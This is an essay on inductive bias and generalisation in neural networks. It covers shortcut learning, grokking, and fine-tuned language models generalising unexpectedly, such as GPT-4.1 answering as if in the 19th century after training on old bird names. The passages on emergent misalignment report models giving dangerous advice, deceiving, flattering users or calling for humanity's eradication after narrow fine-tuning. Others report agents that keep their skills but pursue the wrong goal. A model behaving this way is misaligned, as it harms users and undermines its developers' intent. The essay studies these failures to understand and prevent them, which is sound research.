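With more inputs and varied data, networks still tend to favour rules that combine few inputs. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that certain networks learn single inputs first, then products of two inputs, then larger products. If we code each bit as +1 or −1, XOR is a product of two inputs, so such a network would learn "green" before "grue" under the first encoding and "grue" before "green" under the second. This tendency doesn't hold for every architecture or function.

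One known preference survives re-encoding. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) describes a bias towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer, and proves that in very wide networks this bias grows with the number of ReLU layers. Re-encoding shuffles the inputs, so it doesn't change how many of them get the answer 1. But green and grue each apply to two of the four stones, so this bias cannot favour one over the other.

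Networks can also learn part of the encoding. On the table data, Teney and colleagues got their best results by learning a separate curve for each column and applying it before an ordinary network. They suggest that a language model's embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, may do something similar. If so, the later layers prefer functions that are simple in terms of an encoding that training has already changed.

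### Shortcuts

A preference for simple functions can mislead when an easy feature and a harder one both predict the answer. A classifier that tells white swans from bears can do well by colour alone, but it will fail on polar bears. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish two classes of images, each made by joining two pictures. Images in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and those in the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart. To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one half among the test images and left the other alone. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs had essentially no effect, which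 showed that the networks had ignored the photographs.

The preference can also reduce accuracy on familiar data. Shah and colleagues made artificial datasets in which they could define simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary needs. In one dataset, the networks used only the simplest feature, even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and every other feature allowed 100%.

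A result from Bayesian statistics shows one way in which a less accurate rule can win. According to Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, a Bayesian learner with n examples approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n,

where λ measures the solution's complexity and the loss measures its error. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 10 higher. The simple solution wins until n/ln n reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases in which the complex solution is the one the designers intended. The formula describes Bayesian learning, so applying it to SGD requires a further assumption.

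*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that small networks can show this bias even when no straight boundary separates the classes, and that it can become extreme as the training error approaches zero. Teney and colleagues show that the bias can be adjusted. In a ten-class task where each image joined a digit to a photograph, their ReLU network relied only on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. Activation functions designed for the photographs made the network rely more on them, but with enough training it returned mainly to the digits.

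In another experiment, the right answer increased with both the value of a digit and the intensity of a coloured band. Networks that preferred low complexity used the colour. Networks that preferred intermediate complexity were best at using the digit, and those that preferred higher complexity were worse at it.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades probably relies on something superficial, so we should distrust it even if it passes a held-out test. This is sensible advice, but it uses knowledge about the problem that is not in the training data. Nothing in the joined pictures makes the photograph the correct feature, and the digit is a shortcut only if we wanted the network to recognise vehicles.

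### Predictive features that people cannot see

Some image features predict well even though people don't notice them. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network answer wrongly. In one case, a network classified a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Suppose a faint pattern is slightly brighter than average in pictures of cats and slightly darker in pictures of dogs. The pattern is useful, but an attacker who can change brightness by slightly more than these differences can reverse it, so it is not robust.

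"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether networks use predictive patterns that people don't notice. The researchers took a picture of, say, a dog, made tiny changes until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled the altered picture "cat". They did this for a whole dataset, with target classes chosen at random, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these pictures classified unaltered ones well. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of normal pictures.

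#### Buckner's deeper riddle

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this result with Goodman and Quine. Quine's evolutionary argument for trusting the similarities that people notice doesn't show that other predicates are unfit for prediction, and networks now seem to have found some that predict well. Buckner asks whether science should use these predicates even if nobody can understand them. In protein folding, for example, networks may succeed by using complicated patterns spread along the whole molecule.

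One answer is that these features are real but human senses or minds can't detect them. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. The other answer is that the features are artifacts, which Buckner distinguishes from both signal and noise. A lens flare in a photograph gives reliable information about where the light came from, but is a product of the camera and not part of the scene.

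Buckner doesn't choose between the answers in general, and adds that what counts as an artifact depends partly on our purposes. Buckner proposes finding out which design choices produce which features, then applying two tests. If very different methods find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artifact. If changing the feature changes the thing itself in a predictable way, that is stronger evidence that the feature is real. The first test is weaker than it sounds, because networks that look different often share components such as ReLU and may produce the same artifacts.

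Later work suggests that adversarial examples have several causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are errors caused by blind spots in one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical of Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

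The relabelling experiment shows that at least some of these features are not random noise in the training set. They could still be artifacts, because the final test used pictures from the same collection. A pattern left by the cameras or the file format could predict the labels in that test but not in pictures from elsewhere.

### Late generalisation

The first function a network fits to its training data may not be the one it ends up with. In grokking, a network learns its training examples quickly but starts to answer held-out ones correctly only after much more training.

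The standard examples use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 49 × 2 = 98, which is 1 more than 97. The network got at least 99% of the training problems right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. Inside the network, regular patterns had been forming more gradually.

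Sheppard and colleagues' network used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A common explanation of grokking is that memorising each answer takes larger weights than computing the answers by a rule, so weight decay keeps pushing the network towards the rule after it fits the training data. Weight decay speeds up grokking, but Sheppard and colleagues cite cases of grokking without it, including one in which the weights were growing overall.

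Teney and colleagues attribute the delay to a mismatch between the network's bias and the task. Modular addition produces a repeating pattern, which ReLU is poorly suited to. Their search found a wave-shaped activation function that almost eliminated the delay. The two explanations are compatible, since weight decay also changes which functions a network favours.

Grokking doesn't show that it is generally worth training a network for longer after it has fitted its data. With the joined pictures, longer training moved the network back towards the shortcut. The held-out arithmetic problems also came from the same small, complete set as the training problems, so solving them shows that the network has found the rule for that set, but not how it would extrapolate beyond it.

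## How pretraining changes which generalisation wins

The rule the stone-sorting network learned depended on how its inputs were encoded. A language model's inputs are tokens, but during pretraining its layers learn to compute many other features from them, such as the tone of a passage or the period its writer seems to live in. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, starts from these features. A rule that reuses them may need a much smaller change to the weights than one that groups inputs in ways the features don't capture. So a generalisation that looks broad to us can require only a small change to a pretrained model.

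### Old names for birds

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported a clear example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, for three passes over 208 short exchanges. In each exchange, a user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave a name that was used in the 19th century but no longer is.

Afterwards, the model answered questions on other subjects as if it were still the 19th century. When asked how many states the US has, it gave 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

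At least two rules fit the 208 examples: give old names for birds, and talk as people did in the 19th century. The two rules give different answers to the question about the number of states, and the model's answer followed the second. Most people would have expected the first, since the examples are only about birds.

Two other datasets had similar effects. One used the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia, such as Breslau for Wrocław. A model fine-tuned on it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. In the other, the assistant named only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and the fine-tuned model then took Israel's side on political questions. Betley and colleagues examined this model with a sparse autoencoder and found that features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food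 had not.

They call the effect weird generalisation. Selected experiments gave similar results on several open models, so it is not a quirk of GPT-4.1.

### Three candidate speakers

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result by comparing three personas the assistant could have: a modern speaker, a 19th-century speaker, and a speaker who is from the 19th century only when the subject is birds. They use "persona" to mean a set of behaviours, which need not form one coherent character.

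Suppose, purely for illustration, that before fine-tuning the odds are a million to one against the 19th-century speaker and a billion to one against the birds-only speaker. Suppose also that a modern speaker gives an obsolete bird name in 1% of answers, and that the other two do so in 50%. Each training example then favours either of those two over the modern speaker by 50 to 1.

| Speaker | Prior | Chance of an old name | Probability after 4 examples | Probability after 208 examples |
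|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | almost 1 | 1/100 | 14% | about 10^−347 |
| 19th-century | 10^−6 | 1/2 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 19th-century only about birds | 10^−9 | 1/2 | 0.09% | 0.1% |

The examples soon eliminate the modern speaker but leave the ratio between the other two at a thousand to one, which corresponds to a difference in description length of about 10 bits. Examples fail to separate green from grue in the same way.

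Betley and colleagues give two reasons why the birds-only speaker might have the lower prior. One comes from Turner and others (2025), who fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. For the same performance on the training data, a model that gave harmful answers only about medicine needed larger weight changes than one that gave them generally. Nobody had yet measured this for the bird names.

The other reason is that GPT-4.1's training data must have included a great deal of text by and about people in the 19th century, but presumably none by anyone who wrote as if they lived in the 19th century only when naming birds. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Because the examples were so few and the addition so small, the model probably had to rely on features it already had. Betley and colleagues present this as speculation.

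#### What the explanation did not predict

Betley and colleagues stress that explaining the result afterwards is different from predicting it. They offer no general theory of which narrow datasets will have broad effects, and suspect one would be hard to find.

The calculation gives the right answer because its priors already favour the 19th-century speaker over the birds-only one. If the model had stayed modern on every other subject, we could have explained that equally well by swapping the two priors. The list of candidates may also be incomplete, since a modern speaker who likes old bird names would fit the examples too, and such people exist. To rule this candidate out in advance, we would need a way to measure its prior.

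Chance also plays a part. In another of their experiments, training runs were identical except for their random seed, yet only some produced models that learned a general rule behind the examples and applied it to new cases.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues tried showing the examples to a model in its prompt instead of training on them. They propose that both kinds of evidence add up on one scale:

log odds of a persona = log prior odds + shift from fine-tuning + shift from the prompt.

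But the bird names, the German cities and the Israeli dishes produced essentially no shift when they appeared only in the prompt, even with 90 examples. With the illustrative numbers above, four examples should have been enough. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt works only if the examples point to a coherent persona that is common in the pretraining data. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the same three datasets did change the models' behaviour. It seems more likely that an example doesn't carry the same weight in a prompt as in training. A model that has read 90 old bird names can predict the next one by continuing the list, without changing how it answers other questions.

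### Emergent misalignment

Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and another group of co-authors had fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The examples listed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) are dangerous advice, suggestions of violence as a way to make money, and calls for the eradication of humanity.

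*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls from the original study. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user's request gave an educational purpose for it. The second control is more informative because the assistant's answers were still insecure and only the stated reason for writing them had changed.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain this by asking what sort of character would give the training answer to the training question. A competent and honest assistant rarely puts a hidden flaw in code that someone needs, whereas a malicious one might do so often. If the malicious assistant is again 50 times as likely to do it, a few examples are enough to favour that character. But if a teacher asks for flawed code to show to a class, both assistants will supply it. The ratio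 is then about 1, and no number of such examples changes the odds. Developers can use this by rewording training requests, a method called inoculation prompting.

A third candidate is a speaker who is malicious only when writing code. It fits the training data as well as the generally malicious one, so the data can't explain why the broader persona wins. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and others that the broad solution is easier for a model to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. No run learned the training data as well as the others while behaving much better on other subjects. They tried only one model and one dataset this way, so other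 training methods might still find a narrow solution.

#### How large the effect is

According to the blog post *Emergent Misalignment*, up to 50% of the answers in the original study were misaligned. Such figures are hard to compare between studies. Researchers usually ask a second language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 on two scales, then count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues point out that the resulting rate depends on the judge, thresholds and questions. Some studies use fewer than ten questions.

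Domingues and colleagues therefore assembled 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the questions nor fine-tuning in general explains the misalignment in the other models. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often differed in which behaviours had become worse. This suggests that "misaligned" is our label for several different changes rather than one property that fine-tuning switches on.

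Training on good answers can also cause misalignment, however. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answer to each. Both datasets caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers don't seem to suggest a malicious character, so a simpler explanation is that further training of any kind can undo some of a model's earlier safety training.

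### A persona or a distance?

Researchers disagree about what happens inside these models. The best-known account is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning changes which kind it imitates when it acts as the assistant. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports a single feature that controls emergent misalignment. As Marks and colleagues describe the work, this "toxic persona" feature became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Artificially strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

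This is good evidence that the feature existed before the fine-tuning and affects the answers, but it doesn't show that one persona accounts for all the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several features had become less active in the misaligned models and restored good behaviour when reactivated. For many of these features, suppression in the original model caused little misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues add that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find them more often than their importance warrants.

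#### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strong near the training data and weaker further away. They chose 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity at the end of each prompt and measured how far it was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

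They did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset. In all of them, the prompts nearest to the training data tended to get the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that every increase in distance went with a drop in harmfulness. For the same models before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07.

The −0.73 figure is for groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, and averaging within a group hides most of the variation between individual prompts. It also comes from the layer of each model that gave the best result, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Zhang and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting each question's score from the model's activity before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

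Distance from the training data may also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. In three of the four datasets Li and colleagues used, prompts close to the training data tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset showed no such pattern, so open-endedness can't explain the results there.

Very small changes to a prompt are harder for the theory to explain. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could move the harmfulness score by 50 points or more, and distance barely predicted these shifts in score. Li and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted them better. But they needed scores from the fine-tuned model to find it, so the direction can't be used to forecast a dataset's effects before training.

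#### Format and length

If distance matters, changing the form of the training data should change the effect even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting advice as code and code as advice. In one exchange, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Advice data, which is closer to ordinary questions, produced much more misalignment. Changing only the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

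The persona account can accommodate this, because a strange remark inside a function is weaker evidence about the speaker than the same remark in conversation. But the account didn't predict the size of the drop.

Length can also mislead researchers. Earlier work had suggested that a small amount of good data quickly repairs a misaligned model. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues at first found the same. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and its misalignment fell sharply after only about 40 safe examples. It then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the experiment could not show whether the model had responded to their safety or their length. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky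 advice could misalign the model again. The study covers one model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't show that length explains other reports of recovery.

#### Comparing the two explanations

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. The instructed models were more harmful on average, scoring 50 against 28, but their harmfulness had almost no overall correlation with distance from the fine-tuning data (an average of −0.08, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned models). Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona.

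The average hides large differences between the four models tested. For one, Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so there was almost no contrast. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a villain who behaves the same way everywhere. It is weaker evidence against Marks and colleagues' version, in which training shifts weight among many possible characters, because that version predicts less and is therefore harder to refute.

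Li and colleagues also tested an earlier finding that models misaligned by different datasets change their internal activity in nearly the same direction. They confirmed this for medical and financial advice, whose directions had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. So misalignment probably does not depend on a single internal direction.

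Distance helps to predict where the new behaviour will appear, but not what it will be, since the same measurement would apply to a model trained to talk about goblins. A persona helps to predict which other behaviours will accompany the trained one. The bird names could provide a test of which matters more. If distance matters most, questions about mammals or flowers should get more 19th-century answers than questions about inventions. If the persona matters most, the answers should depend mainly on how much the two centuries differ on the subject.

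In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on new behaviours, each under a fixed instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant". The further an instruction moved a model's internal activity from its default state, the more closely the new behaviour stayed tied to that instruction, with a correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. They then trained a model to answer as it does by default even under a "playful" instruction. Sycophancy learned later under that instruction spread much more widely, and the gap between its rate under the playful instruction and its average rate elsewhere fell from 26 to 6 percentage points. The wider spread could mean that training had altered a persona shared by all contexts, or just that the contexts had become more alike.

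### How far the spread is predictable

Once researchers have seen a few models generalise from one subject to another, they can often predict how far the next one will. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how often the same behaviour appeared on others. They converted each rate to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. On this scale the relationship was close to a straight line:

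position on the new subject = a + b × position on the training subject.

With the invented values a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to 50% of home repair questions. A model that gives them to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of home repair questions. In the actual experiments, different models and training settings mostly fell along the same line for a given pair of subjects.

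The main test was to fit the line without one of the models and then predict that model's results. The predictions typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe answers. In one exception, the training subject was extreme sports and the new one was medicine, and the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four.

This helps people who train many similar models, but it requires earlier results for the same pair of subjects. It would not have helped anyone foresee that bird names would affect an answer about the number of US states, because nobody would have thought to measure that pair.

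### Frequency in place of entrenchment

For a pretrained model, a rough counterpart of Goodman's entrenchment is how often a category organised the text it learned from. "19th-century speaker" often did, while "19th-century speaker, but only about birds" never did, so the second category is gerrymandered relative to the pretraining data, even though it may be what a developer wants.

The best test would be to change the pretraining data and see whether the generalisation changes too. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and others (2026) that comes close. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the resulting assistants behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made them behave better. Researchers could run a similar test for the bird names by adding texts in which modern people use the old names, then repeating the fine-tuning. If frequency matters as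 Betley and colleagues suppose, the model should be more likely to keep answering as if it were in the present day.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, apply Goodman's idea to the choice of ethical principles for a model. They wrote four sets of principles, based on consequences, duties, virtues and obedience to humans, and fine-tuned versions of a small model on answers that followed one of the four. Some versions learned from a wide range of harmful requests, and others only from requests about harassment or only from requests about illegal acts. In the reverse of emergent misalignment, the narrow training also made the models safer on other kinds of request, including kinds that the researchers had carefully removed from the training data.

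The four sets of principles ranked differently after broad training than after narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a set of ethical principles extends well to new cases only if pretraining has given the model a robust representation of it. The rankings show that the four sets differ in how well they extend, but confirming the reason would require measuring how well the model represented each one before fine-tuning.

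Frequency in text differs from Goodman's entrenchment, which counts the occasions on which people actually relied on a predicate to make predictions. Pretraining text also contains fiction, jokes and quotations, so a type of villain that exists only in novels can appear often. A generalisation based on a frequent category may therefore win even if nobody has ever used that category to predict anything real.

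Anyone who fine-tunes a model should include kinds of speaker when listing the rival generalisations. For the bird names, the list should include "lives in the 19th century", "is reading from an old field guide" and "is a modern birdwatcher with old-fashioned tastes", as well as "gives old names for birds". All four fit the 208 examples, but asking the model a few questions about other subjects would distinguish between them.

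## Testing which generalisation a trained model has learned

The question about the number of US states was a separating case for the bird-name model. Testing a model on such cases is the most direct way to find out which rule it follows. But it doesn't show whether the same training would produce the same rule again, or what the model would carry over to a new task.

### Separating cases

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to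 a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or dies also fails to collect the coin, so researchers can't tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill by a low score alone and have to look at what the agent did instead.

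To interpret a model's score on separating cases, we need to know what the rival rule would score on them. Otherwise, a middling score can look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a moved coin. A baseline that ignored the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The agent's extra 3.6 percentage points may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

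More than two generalisations can fit the training data. "Go to the wall at the end" fits the training levels as well as "go right" does. To distinguish these two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go right" describes its behaviour better.

The agent's network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. A single training run had therefore produced two different wrong generalisations, and watching the agent play reveals only the actor's.

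#### Rare cases hardly affect an average

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

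*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with the wrong goal can come close to the highest possible average reward if cases that separate that goal from the intended one are rare enough in training. Suppose that one level in 1,000 has a coin away from the right-hand end, and that an agent following "go right" gets no reward there and full reward everywhere else. It loses only 0.1% of the available reward, so the training signal for correcting it is weak.

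A held-out test drawn from the same levels has the same weakness, because a model that learned "go right" would score 99.9% on it. Anyone testing a model should therefore deliberately construct cases where the candidate generalisations lead to different behaviour, and report those results separately from the overall average.

#### When the training gives no right answer

Some separating cases have no correct answer. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training did not determine whether colour or shape should count, so the result shows only the agent's inductive bias.

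In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale by training 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Each agent later faced every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 trials per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that the agent had never seen.

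The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as chess ratings do for players, and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So these agents usually had a stable order of preference even among objects they hadn't been trained on.

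Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Both studies used convolutional networks, a type designed for images, so neither shape nor colour always matters more in such networks. In Brown and Young's mazes, the cross shape had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest, which suggests that the outcome depends on the particular shapes and colours.

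Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the value of each of its features, in proportion to how noticeable that feature is to the network, until the goal's total value reaches a fixed level. For example, that level could be 1 and shape could be three times as noticeable as colour, with an agent trained first on red crosses and then on black crosses.

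| | Cross | Red | Black | Red cross in total | Black cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| After the second stage | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.19 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the agent already values a black cross at 0.75. It has only 0.25 left to learn, and three quarters of that goes to the shape. The agent learns to pursue black crosses successfully, but still prefers the red object when offered both. A test that presents only the latest goal would not reveal this preference.

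The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 parameters, shared across an enlarged set of 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much its preferences depended on chance.

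### Retraining with different random seeds

To measure the role of chance, we can repeat training with different random seeds, which change details such as the starting weights and the order of examples. If the new models disagree on cases that separate the candidate rules, the data and the training method did not determine which rule the model learned.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier added on top and the order of the training examples.

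All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the usual kind. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on examples designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the second uses only words from the first. This gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best model was far from reliable, but some had apparently adopted the shortcut completely and others had not.

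On the ordinary examples, pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The models also behaved fairly consistently on five of the six main categories in the special set. They differed greatly where the shortcut about shared words gives the wrong answer.

Researchers who repeat only the fine-tuning can underestimate how much chance affects their results. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares pairs of models that shared a pretraining run with pairs that did not.

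| Test examples | Agreement, same pretraining run | Agreement, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| Shortcuts give the wrong answer | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks with equal training performance can compute their answers in essentially different ways, so standard tests cannot give enough assurance about widely used systems. The BERT results support the claim that such networks can differ in how they compute their answers. They also show that better-chosen test examples can expose some of the differences, provided someone has thought of the right shortcut to test for.

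#### A third rule that nobody listed

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* what can happen when the list of rival generalisations is incomplete. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training examples. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested.

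| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Starts with an opening bracket? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `(()` | no | no | yes | yes |
| `())(` | yes | no | yes | no |
| `))((` | yes | no | no | no |

Every network classified at least 99% of new examples correctly when they were of the same kinds as the training data. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, most networks fell into two groups, one for each rule. A third, smaller group output yes if the string started with an opening bracket.

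This third rule gets only half of the negative training examples right, so those networks can't have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of input they were trained on. A model can therefore follow one rule on ordinary inputs and another on unusual ones.

A network using the third rule accepts some badly nested strings and rejects others, so from its score alone it could easily look as if it had half learned the nesting rule. The pattern of its individual answers shows which rule it is using.

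The networks differed in depth and weight decay as well as in their seeds, so only some of the variation is due to chance. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler must depend on the network.

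#### Agreement between runs

If runs with different seeds all give the same answer on a separating case, we know only that the training reliably produces that answer. Changing the seed does not remove a bias that comes from the architecture or the data. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments behaved consistently across several seeds, and the CoinRun agents consistently went the wrong way.

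### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test which rules a pretrained model tends to learn from a little data about a new task, whereas the tests so far examine rules that a model has already learned for a task. They take the idea from the no-free-lunch theorem. No learner does well on every function, so the functions a model tends to learn from limited data reveal its assumptions.

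To use their inductive bias probe, we first need a hypothesis about how the model should group its inputs. Vafa and colleagues call the groups states. In a board game, for example, each input is a list of moves and its state is the resulting position of the pieces. Two different lists can lead to the same position. The simplest version of the probe has four steps:

1. Give each state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
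2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small number of inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, each time starting from the original model.

If the model groups inputs as the hypothesis says, two inputs in the same state should always get the same prediction, whatever the labels are. Two inputs in different states should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues measure these two properties separately:

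Respecting state: R-IB = P(same prediction, given that two inputs are in the same state)

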